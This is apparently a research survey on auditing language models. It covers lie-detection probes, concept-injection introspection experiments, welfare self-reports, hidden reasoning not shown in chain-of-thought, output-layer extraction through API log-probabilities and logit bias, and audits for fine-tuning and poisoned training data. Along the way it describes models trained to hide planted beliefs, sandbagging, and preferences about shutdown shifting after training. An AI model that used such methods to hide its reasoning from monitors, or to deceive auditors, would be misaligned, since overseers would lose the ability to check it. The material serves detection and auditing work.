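Asking a model directly whether it lied is more useful if the examiner ignores the answer and probes the model's activations instead. Cooney and colleagues asked models whether they had lied in the last message and trained a probe on the activations at the point where they answered yes or no. The probe scored 0.81 on prompted lies but only 0.65 on trained ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a similar method, inserting an exchange in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes, then applying a probe. This improved detection on two of three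 datasets with Llama models but worsened it with Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot justify, for example, 95 per cent confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They think it more plausible that the detectors could provide some of the evidence in a wider audit.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Researchers can check whether a model has lied by comparing its answer with the right one, which they know. Self-reports, in which a model describes its own state, are usually harder to check because nobody has an independent record of the state. They may also be imitations, since the training text is full of people describing their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey addressed these problems by creating the state himself. The experiments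 need white-box access, although the method they test is asking the model an ordinary question.

Lindsey picked 50 words at random. For each one he asked the model to talk about the word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. This left a list of numbers associated with that word in particular, which he called a concept vector. He then started a new conversation, explained that researchers could inject thoughts into the model, and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed this text, he added the vector to its hidden states at one layer:

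altered hidden state = original hidden state + strength × concept vector

The change resembles the one behind Golden Gate Claude, except that the model now has to report it.

Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed that a thought had been injected, and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept. Otherwise, a model could write a sentence about bread, notice that it was out of place, and infer from its own text that a thought had been injected.

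Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. With no injection, Anthropic's released models produced no false positives in 100 trials. At lower strengths the model tended to report nothing, and at higher ones the concept dominated the output and the text became garbled. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

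With these rates, a positive report is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, and that the model correctly reports a fifth of them and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance that the trial contained an injection falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. The false-alarm rate also depends on the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies to an injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

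Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own written words. Fourth, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. If someone pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because that word has become likely. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether there was an injected thought, which it could not answer just by naming the concept. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

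Another of his experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer apparently depended on those earlier activations, which he had altered.

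### Replications and the trouble with "yes"

The models in Lindsey's experiments belong to Anthropic, so outside researchers repeated the work on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At each model's best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54 per cent of usable replies and Llama in 32 per cent. Neither claimed to detect one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They named the right concept less often, Qwen in at most 14 per cent of replies and Llama in at most 13 per cent.

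Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, but they did not. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, then fill in a plausible answer. They point out that an influential theory of human introspection describes people in much the same way.

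*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise found that, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injection and naming it depend on largely separate processes. It also showed how much training affects the reports. Before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma claimed an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. The finished assistant detected 10.8 per cent of injections and raised no false alarms. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts, so they removed the pattern of activity that produces refusals. Detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. So when a model says it notices nothing, it may be repeating a denial it learned in training.

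Some of the signal may not appear in the model's written answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) applied the injection to Qwen-32B only during the first turn of the conversation and found traces of it in the scores behind the model's later answers.

An injection could make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, whether or not the model detects the injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested for this by measuring how far an injection shifted the log-odds of "yes" over "no", both for the question about injected thoughts and for unrelated questions. The shifts were about the same, and both papers concluded that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* tested small open models and acknowledges that a much larger one such as Claude Opus 4 may differ. Lindsey had run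 a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no general shift towards "yes".

Lederman and Mahowald found that injections did not make Qwen say yes to plain factual questions. At many layers, though, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At other layers, it was more likely to say this about itself. Even at those layers, at one setting, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands.

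In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise an objection that also applies to large models. In Lindsey's design, the model is in an unusual state in exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a model that could sense only that its state was unusual would get every answer right. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even after being instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

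They also doubt that accuracy alone could establish introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state grew too large would be accurate, but nobody would call it introspection. Singh and colleagues found a related weakness in experiments where a model predicts labels computed from its own activations. A classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the model, so the model's success was weaker evidence of inside knowledge than it had seemed.

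An evaluator who wants to use a model's self-reports to detect tampering may not care whether they count as introspection. Confusion between injections and strange prompts is a bigger practical problem, because an evaluator's own prompts are often strange.

### Reports of feelings

In an injection experiment, researchers can check a model's report against what they injected. They have no such record for valence, which is whether a state is good or bad for the one in it. If a model writes that it is distressed or that it is fine, they have nothing to check either statement against. Lindsey faced a small version of this problem when some replies to injections described an emotional reaction. His method could confirm only that the model had noticed something and named it correctly.

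One argument holds that the part of a system that reports feelings may not be connected to the part that has them, if any part does. Developers train a model first to produce likely text and later to produce text that people rate highly. They never compare what the model writes about a feeling with the feeling itself. The model can therefore learn to write fluently about contentment or misery, whatever else is going on inside it. A good enough instrument might detect a lie, but even a perfect lie detector would miss this problem if the reporting part has no information about the feeling.

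People accept one another's reports of pain partly because they share a nervous system and an evolutionary history, and because each person knows from experience that pain and complaints about it go together. None of these reasons applies to a language model. Functionalists, however, hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. On their view, an internal state that drives a model to avoid things, influences its decisions and leads it to complain is distress. Researchers can look for such a state, which would make valence measurable in principle. They would still have to find out which of a model's many internal states play this role, and whether the model's reports depend on them. Concept injection could help with the second question, but it could not show that the state was bad for the model.

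In *Position*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to how feelings in AI systems are measured, without taking a side on whether such systems could have them. Their first objection is that developers build both the system and its signs of welfare, so training can increase or reduce expressions of distress. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a leading model on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious. Its stated preferences then shifted on 20 matters that the training had not mentioned, including being shut down. A single written instruction could produce similar effects. Evaluators can also choose signs that suit the verdict they want. This already happens with fish, which count as capable of suffering if the test is whether painkillers change their behaviour, but not if it is whether their brains resemble human pain circuits.

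The second complaint is that no outside event would expose a bad measure. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a fraud-detection system in Michigan that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. The victims sued, and the state had to change the system. If a welfare measure missed real suffering in a model, no comparable lawsuit or forced correction would follow.

A fair answer is that doctors have no ground truth for depression or chronic pain either. Xiao and colleagues reply that doctors can compare several independent measures of a body that nobody designed to score well on them. All measures of a model depend on the same adjustable weights, so agreement between them may show only that training shaped them together. The objection is strongest against a score that a company can train towards and then publish, and the paper recommends against using welfare scores to decide whether to release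 a model. It is weaker against research on narrower questions, such as whether a report changes when a particular internal state changes.

### Comparing reports with J-space

One such line of research compares a model's self-reports with readings of its activations. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into the words a model is disposed to produce next. They called the set of internal representations that the lens picks out "J-space".

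A small exploratory project then used J-space to build a measure of valence. Each prompt opened with a sentence that reassured the model, threatened to replace it, or did neither, and then gave it a task. At each token of the opening sentence, the project took the ten words that the lens ranked highest in certain layers. The score was the difference between how many of those words were on a list about flourishing and how many were on a list about distress. Afterwards, the project asked the model whether it had found the message positive, neutral or distressing.

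The score matched the intended tone of the prompt more often than the model's self-report did: 74 per cent of the time against 44 for Gemma 3 4B, 64 against 30 for Mistral Small 24B, and 76 against 50 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Picking one of the three answers at random would be right about a third of the time. Compared with the score, Gemma's self-reports were on average too cheerful and Mistral's too gloomy, so no single correction would fix both models' self-reports.

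This comparison uses the tone of a sentence as its ground truth, which is not the same as the welfare of a model. A system that merely understood a threat might also bring up words about failure. When the project shifted the activations from the threatened pattern towards the reassured one, the score moved, but both patterns came from the same kind of prompt. The two measures may disagree because they describe different moments. The signal was clearest at the opening sentence and had faded by the end of the prompt, and the model gave its report later.

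### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning offers more to examine than a yes or a no, and Cooney and colleagues got their best results from it, but it is an incomplete record. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 leading models answer immediately, without written reasoning, and placed a fixed run of irrelevant words or numbers before the answer. On some tasks this padding raised accuracy by as much as 13 percentage points, so the models had done useful work that did not appear in their text. With the padding, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without doing worse on its main task. These were artificial puzzles, and the researchers do not claim that padding would hide real misconduct from a monitor. However, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had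 become harder to monitor.

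## Output probabilities as a view of the hidden state

A model computes log-probabilities directly from its final hidden state, so they reveal more about that state than the printed answer does. An observer can work backwards from them to the hidden state, although each reading gives only a little information about it.

### One direction at a time

Call the final hidden state z. For every token in its vocabulary, the model also has a fixed list of numbers, u, which is as long as z. The token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product z · u: multiply the first number in z by the first in u, the second by the second, and so on, then add the products. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use this to show what log-odds measure. Write u₊ and u₋ for the lists that belong to two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Then:

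log-probability of "yes" = z · u₊ − C

log-probability of "no" = z · u₋ − C

log-odds = (z · u₊ − C) − (z · u₋ − C) = z · (u₊ − u₋)

An observer who sees only a few log-probabilities cannot calculate C, the logarithm of the softmax total, but it cancels out of the difference.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with z = (1, 2), u₊ = (1, 0) and u₋ = (0, 1). The logit of "yes" is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and the logit of "no" is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the log-odds are −1. Adding a third token, "maybe", with the list (1, 1) and therefore a logit of 3, gives probabilities of about 0.09 for "yes", 0.24 for "no" and 0.67 for "maybe". The log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" are then −2.41 and −1.41, so the log-odds are still −1.

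Any hidden state whose second number exceeds the first by one, such as (7, 8), also has log-odds of −1. Log-odds measure only how far the hidden state extends in the direction u₊ − u₋. Gaperon's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so the log-odds for one pair of answers leave 4,095 independent directions unmeasured.

This also limits what an evaluator can learn by changing a prompt and watching the log-odds. If the change moves the hidden state by Δz, then

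change in log-odds = length of Δz × length of (u₊ − u₋) × cosine of the angle between them

A large change in the hidden state has no effect on the log-odds if it is at right angles to the readout direction, while a small change along that direction can reverse the answer. Stable log-odds therefore don't show that nothing changed inside the model. The log-odds also describe only the last layer, where many models rescale the hidden state before computing logits, which removes any information about its original length.

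### From many readings to the output layer

The log-odds of other pairs of answers measure z along other directions. In the example, the log-odds of "maybe" over "no" are z · (1, 0) = 1, which is the first number in z. The second number is larger by one, so it is 2. These two log-odds are enough to recover the whole state if the observer knows the list for each token.

Outsiders do not know these lists for a closed model, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that log-probabilities can also reveal much about them. The method depends on the vocabulary being much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, whereas hidden states usually have a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently. In the example, the logit of "maybe" always equals the sum of the other two. Someone who knew nothing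 about the model could collect logits for many prompts, notice this pattern, and conclude that the model computes all three logits from only two numbers.

With a real model, the researchers send more random prompts than the hidden state has numbers and arrange the resulting logits in a table Q, with one column for each prompt. This table is the product of two others:

Q = W × H

W is the output layer, which contains the list for every token, and H contains the hidden state for every prompt. The number of independent columns in the table Q, called its rank, cannot exceed the size of the hidden state, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals that size. Rounding errors make the rank hard to count directly, so the researchers use singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into independent patterns ordered by strength, and look for a sharp drop in strength. For Pythia 1.4B,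 an open model with hidden states of 2,048 numbers, the drop came after 2,047 patterns. The estimate was within one of the true size for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The same decomposition recovers the output layer W only up to a linear transformation, so it gives W × G for some unknown square matrix G. G can't be determined from the outputs alone. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every number in the hidden states would leave all the logits the same.

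Companies did not provide complete lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four unlikely tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside the token that was most likely without the bias. They subtracted that token's log-probability from each of the other four, which cancelled C, and then subtracted the known bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them every logit relative to that of the most likely token.

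The attack recovered the hidden sizes of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2, and their output layers for $4 and $12. OpenAI, which had given permission for the tests, confirmed the sizes. The researchers also found the hidden sizes of two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, for $200 and $800, but withheld them at OpenAI's request. They did not extract those models' output layers, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000. In the same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) described the same weakness and estimated the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096.

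Even without knowing G, an auditor can use the recovered output layer, W × G, and enough log-probabilities for a prompt to solve for that prompt's final hidden state in scrambled coordinates. A linear probe can learn just as well from these numbers as from the originals, because the scrambling is linear. Log-probabilities could therefore in principle replace access to the last layer's activations. At four tokens per query, however, reading one hidden state of 4,096 numbers would take about a thousand queries.

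OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, making the attack impossible or more expensive. The defences the paper suggests all have drawbacks. Removing the bias option affects developers who use it to control a model's output, and adding noise to the logits makes them less useful to everyone. A provider could also falsify the measured size of the hidden state. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768 by adding random numbers to its final hidden state. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer.

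### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The size of a hidden state says nothing about what a model tends to do. Log-probabilities are more informative about that when the observer can compare them with those of another version of the same model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use such a comparison to find out what a model learned in fine-tuning. They expect training on a subject to raise the scores of related words slightly in all contexts, even where the model's written output does not change. Their method has four steps:

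1. Take 1,000 ordinary web documents and give the first 30 tokens of each to both the original and the fine-tuned model. This provides 30,000 positions to compare.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's logit from the fine-tuned model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears among these 100 across all positions, and rank the tokens by that count.

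One test model was a small version of Qwen3 that researchers had fine-tuned on false claims about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" was higher than in the original model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, and the average change was 2.94. An increase of 2.94 multiplies the odds of "cake" against an unaffected word by about 19. "Cake" would still be an unlikely next word in most web pages, so someone reading only the output would probably not notice the change.

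Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which needs white-box access because it averages the differences between the two models' activations. To make the fine-tuning harder to detect, they diluted the cake documents with increasing amounts of ordinary text, up to twice the amount of cake text. A language model rated how many of the tokens listed by each method were relevant. An AI agent, which could also question both models, used each list to try to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Diff Mining did better on both measures at every level of dilution, although it needs only outputs. The comparison covers one family of small models and one rival method.

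The method also found traces of concealed knowledge. Researchers had trained one model to play a guessing game without revealing the secret word, "smile". The highest-ranked tokens included "selfies" and "photographs", which would help an auditor but not reveal the word.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. The model was then trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief. "AI" ranked first, which pointed to the common theme. The results also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief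 about answers in Spanish.

These matches are easier to see if you already have the list of 52 beliefs. An auditor can't tell from the word "chocolate" what the model believes about chocolate, and the ranking also contains digits, prepositions, and words such as "math" and "Tech" that could mean almost anything. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the method first, to get an idea of where to look.

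Diff Mining works as well with log-probabilities as with logits, because switching between them changes all the differences at a given position by the same amount, so their order stays the same. A short list of top tokens is a bigger problem, because the words that reveal the fine-tuning, such as "cake", are usually too unlikely to appear among the top five. If the two models' top fives have no tokens in common, there is nothing to subtract. Kocher and colleagues suggest estimating the missing values, or sampling many continuations of the same prompt, as possible solutions.

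### Finding a poisoned task with five tokens

Five tokens can be enough for an auditor to find where a model changed, if identifying the changed words can wait. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) applies this to poisoned training data. In the paper's attack, someone adds 10 to 50 corrupted examples to 1,000 harmless ones so that the fine-tuned model inserts chosen content into its answers to one kind of task. For instance, the model might mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short poem. The attack has no trigger phrase to search for, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the content.

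The first stage of the audit covers 141 candidate tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each. The original model continues each prompt by up to 64 tokens. Both models then process the same text, and the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token at every position. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

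D(p, q) = ½ × sum of p × log(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log(q ÷ m)

Each sum runs over the tokens. The result is zero when the two models' predictions match exactly and grows as the predictions become more different. The auditor averages the result over each task and shortlists the three tasks with the highest averages.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A random shortlist would have contained the poisoned task for about two of the 108.

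| Probabilities used at each position | Models with the poisoned task in the top three |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 73 |
| Five likeliest tokens, plus one total for the rest | 76 |
| Five likeliest tokens, rescaled to add up to 1 | 65 |

An auditor can calculate the total probability of all tokens outside the top five by subtracting the five probabilities from 1, so the better of the two short versions, which keeps this total, requires no extra access. Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to 1 discards information about how much probability moved into or out of the top five.

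When the researchers used all tokens, the poisoned task ranked first for only 12 of the 108 models, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. In a second stage, the auditor therefore samples full answers from both models on the shortlisted tasks and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. The complete audit, using all tokens in the first stage, named the right task for 56 of the 108 models. Many of the attacks had barely worked, and the audit named the right task for 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

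The researchers also tried the text search on all 141 tasks, without using probabilities to narrow them down. This search flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones. The auditor could therefore learn much more with the probabilities than from the text alone. White-box access did not improve the researchers' ability to find the task, whether they compared attention or hidden states.

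The audit's success depends on the harmless training data. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the models with 40 or 100 harmless tasks from the same collection as the candidates, instead of 20, the complete audit identified the right task for at most two of them, down from eight. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but required 3.3 times as much text generation in the second stage. The poisoned task must also be among the candidates. When the researchers removed it, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed the audit as clean.

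Both this audit and Diff Mining need the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. Someone who downloads a modified open model can realistically get the two models, but an outsider who can query only the finished version of a closed model can use neither method.

### Which companies provide log-probabilities

As of October 2026, even five log-probabilities are difficult to get from the leading closed models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, users can request log-probabilities only if they turn the model's reasoning off. They can do so with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to another OpenAI guide, reasoning can't be turned off in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol either. The guides imply that OpenAI's most capable models provide no log-probabilities. The log-probabilities that are available come from a model answering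 without reasoning first, which may behave differently from the same model in normal use.

Chlenski and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family don't provide output probabilities to users. But developers who posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, obtained some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Several of these models returned server errors when the developers asked for the probabilities of more than one token per position.

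Google appears to have reduced access to log-probabilities. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on Google's Vertex AI platform as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Later, a user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now produced a message that the model did not support them. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are individual users' experiences, and access may differ between Google's services.

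Anyone who runs an open model can record the probability of every token. But these probabilities are scarce for closed models, which outsiders cannot inspect in any other way.

### What helps an auditor also helps a copier

Auditors want the same kind of log-probabilities that revealed the output layers of ada and babbage. Finlayson and colleagues describe using them both to extract information about a model and to audit it. The pattern that reveals a model's hidden size also acts as a fingerprint, because it comes from that model's own output layer. Outsiders can use it to identify which model produced a set of outputs, or to check for certain kinds of unannounced update.

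OpenAI's API once gave log-probabilities for the tokens in a user's prompt as well as for those the model generated, but OpenAI removed the prompt option in 2023. That option would have made the attack by Carlini and colleagues cheaper. Its removal also hinders auditors. The poisoning audit needs log-probabilities for prompt tokens because the fine-tuned model must process text that the original model wrote. Without them, an auditor would have to send a separate request for each position, or up to about 270,000 requests for the full set of candidate tasks.

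However, a provider could block the known attacks and still support the poisoning audit by withdrawing the option to add a bias to chosen tokens while continuing to return five log-probabilities. Every attack that Carlini and colleagues describe needs the bias option, but the first stage of the audit does not. They suggest a milder restriction, in which users may have either feature but not both in the same request, and warn that other settings might leak the same information. Ordinary black-box access already allows distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model to imitate another's answers, and they leave open whether stealing one layer is more dangerous than that.

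Fear of copying may not explain the current restrictions. In its guide for GPT-6, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings and the settings that control randomness in the same cases, which suggests a broader limit on models that reason before answering. Without log probabilities, evaluators lose a signal that made the 48-question lie detector much better at recognising sycophantic answers.

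## How much access lie detection needs

An evaluator who asks a company for log-probabilities or activations should be able to say how much they would reveal beyond the text. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for lie detection in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small probes to separate a model's lies from its honest replies, and varied how much information about the model each probe received, its number of training examples, and its size. The four models were Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion weights), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). All are open, so the researchers could record everything and then withhold parts of it, as a company might.

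### How Liars' Bench labels a lie

The lies come from Liars' Bench, a collection that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built for testing lie detectors. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on one part of it, called instructed deception. In this part, a user asks whether a simple statement is true or false, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message, tells it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one lie, Llama replied that the statement was false and that Bishkek was a kind of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine.

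A false reply is not enough for the label. Liars' Bench includes a statement for a given model only if that model judged it correctly under at least four neutral prompts. A reply in this part of the collection is therefore a lie if three things hold:

1. The system prompt told the model to deceive.
2. The model gave the wrong answer.
3. The same model gives the right answer when nothing pushes it to lie.

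Without the third condition, the label would cover errors as well as lies. If Llama had always mistaken Bishkek for a dish, its reply would have been an error, and a probe trained on many such replies could score well by detecting ignorance. The neutral answers count as honest, as do correct answers the model gave despite the instruction to deceive.

### What the probes received

The researchers ran each stored conversation through its model once and recorded the numbers the model computed for the reply. Every probe received the user's message and the reply, but never the system prompt. The researchers converted this text to counts of word pieces, compressed the counts into 128 numbers, and added a measure of length, so the probes had no information about word order.

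At the next level of access, the probe also received eight figures about probabilities. Three were the average, the minimum and the spread of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the reply. Two were the average and the maximum entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all possible next tokens)

Entropy is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two tokens. The other three figures were the share of tokens with a probability above 0.5, the log-probability that the reply would end where it did, and the logarithm of the reply's length.

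The researchers next used hidden states, starting with one 97 per cent of the way through the network, then those at 95, 90, 80, 60 and 20 per cent. They averaged each hidden state over the tokens of the reply and compressed it from more than 5,000 numbers to 256.

For each new level, they trained a small neural network on the new information and left the networks from earlier levels unchanged. The probe's score combined their outputs:

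score = a₀g₀ + a₁g₁ + … + b

Here g₀ is the output of the network that read the text, g₁ is the output of the one that read the probability figures, and so on. The a's and b are fitted numbers. The training set ranged from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, and each small network had between about 1,200 and 30,000 weights. No statement appeared in both the training and the test data.

### What each level added

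These are the average AUROCs across the four models, using the largest probes:

| Information available to the probe | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Text and eight probability figures | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden state nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden states | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

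The hidden state nearest the output helped most, adding 0.13 on average across all the training set sizes, while each further hidden state added 0.01 or less. In the same researchers' test for falsified responses, the layer nearest the input also helped. The gain from the hidden state nearest the output was about 0.20 with 100 transcripts but only 0.08 with 3,000, so a hidden state helps more when an evaluator has fewer labelled lies. One hidden state and 100 transcripts gave 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without any hidden state.

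Those 3,000 transcripts had limited variety because each model's training data contained only about 300 to 330 different statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts for each. The sample included every statement before it reached 3,000, so the last transcripts added only more replies to the same statements. More varied examples might have narrowed the gap further.

With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. A logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the best neural network in almost every case.

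The value of access also depended on the model. With 3,000 transcripts and probes of about 2,000 weights per level, text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model on which hidden states further from the output clearly continued to help, but the compression may explain much of this, because one complete hidden state was as useful as six compressed ones. A logistic regression scored 0.994 with Mistral's complete hidden state nearest the output, 0.971 with the compressed version of that state, and 0.992 with all six compressed hidden states.

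### The instruction inside the hidden state

The researchers didn't give the probes the system prompt, but they included it in the model's input when they recorded the hidden states. Attention carries information from the prompt into every token of the reply, so a probe that reads those hidden states may be able to detect the order to deceive, even if it detects nothing about lying.

A detector that recognised only an order to deceive would have an AUROC of at least 0.93 on Gemma's replies. Liars' Bench kept 448 statements for Gemma, each with at least four correct neutral answers, so at least 1,792 of the 2,087 honest replies came without such an order. All 3,109 lies came after one. The detector would therefore flag every lie and at most 14 per cent of the honest replies. The probability figures have the same weakness, because an order to deceive makes a wrong answer much more likely.

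Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned something about the system prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues had shown that published probes that scored well fell below chance when true and false answers followed the same instruction. The gain may therefore be smaller than 0.13 for lies the model wasn't told to tell, which are the ones evaluators most want to find.

### What success from text alone means

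A probe that receives only compressed word counts can hardly check whether Bishkek is a city. If it still ranks a lie above an honest reply 91 per cent of the time, the lies in this test must be worded differently from the honest replies. Perhaps a model that invents a false answer also tends to invent an explanation for it, as Llama did with the Kyrgyz dish. An evaluator could use such habits to detect lies, but they are weak evidence of what the model believes, and the probe would miss lies told in plainer words.

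High scores from text also leave less room for improvement from hidden states, so Gemma's small gain from full access does not mean that its activations contain less information than Mistral's.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a more extreme case. They tested text-based detectors of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. The detector caught 89 per cent of the deceptive texts when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2 per cent when both came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could separate honest texts from two different models just as readily. Goyal and colleagues avoided this error by training a separate probe for each model.

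Lin and colleagues also examined monitoring by a second, trusted language model, and found that it treated wrong answers as more suspicious. Such a monitor will tend to confuse errors with deception, which the labels in Liars' Bench are meant to prevent.

### The best of 64 runs

Goyal and colleagues repeated every combination of access, data and probe size 64 times, using eight random selections of the data and eight random starting points for the probe. The AUROCs above are averages over those runs. The paper's contour plots, which show how much extra data can make up for reduced access, instead use the highest of the 64 scores on the test data.

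An auditor could achieve the best run's score only by luck, because choosing that run requires knowing the answers to the test. For Mistral, with text alone and 560 transcripts, the average score was 0.71 and the best run scored 0.76. The fMRI study had a similar problem, because it tried several numbers of brain connections and reported the result from the best one.

Choosing the best run also favours low access, since weaker probes vary more from run to run. With 3,000 transcripts, full access improved Mistral's average by 0.206 but its best run by only 0.187. The contour plots therefore make access look slightly less valuable than it was in a typical run. Results were least stable for the smallest probes. With 100 transcripts and one hidden state from Qwen, changing only the random starting point produced AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.131, as large as the average benefit of the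 hidden state.

### New kinds of lies

Few auditors will have labelled examples of the lie they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues therefore applied their finished probes to three other kinds of lies from Liars' Bench, without any refitting:

- **Denied knowledge.** A user announces a harmful plan and asks only whether the model knows the answer to a technical question. The model lies if it denies knowledge that it has shown elsewhere.
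- **Wrong choice.** A similar user asks for the answer to a multiple-choice question as a single letter. The model lies if it picks a different letter from the one it gives in a neutral setting.
- **False self-description.** The model has to say, for instance, whether it is selfish or supportive. It lies if it claims the opposite of its usual answer.

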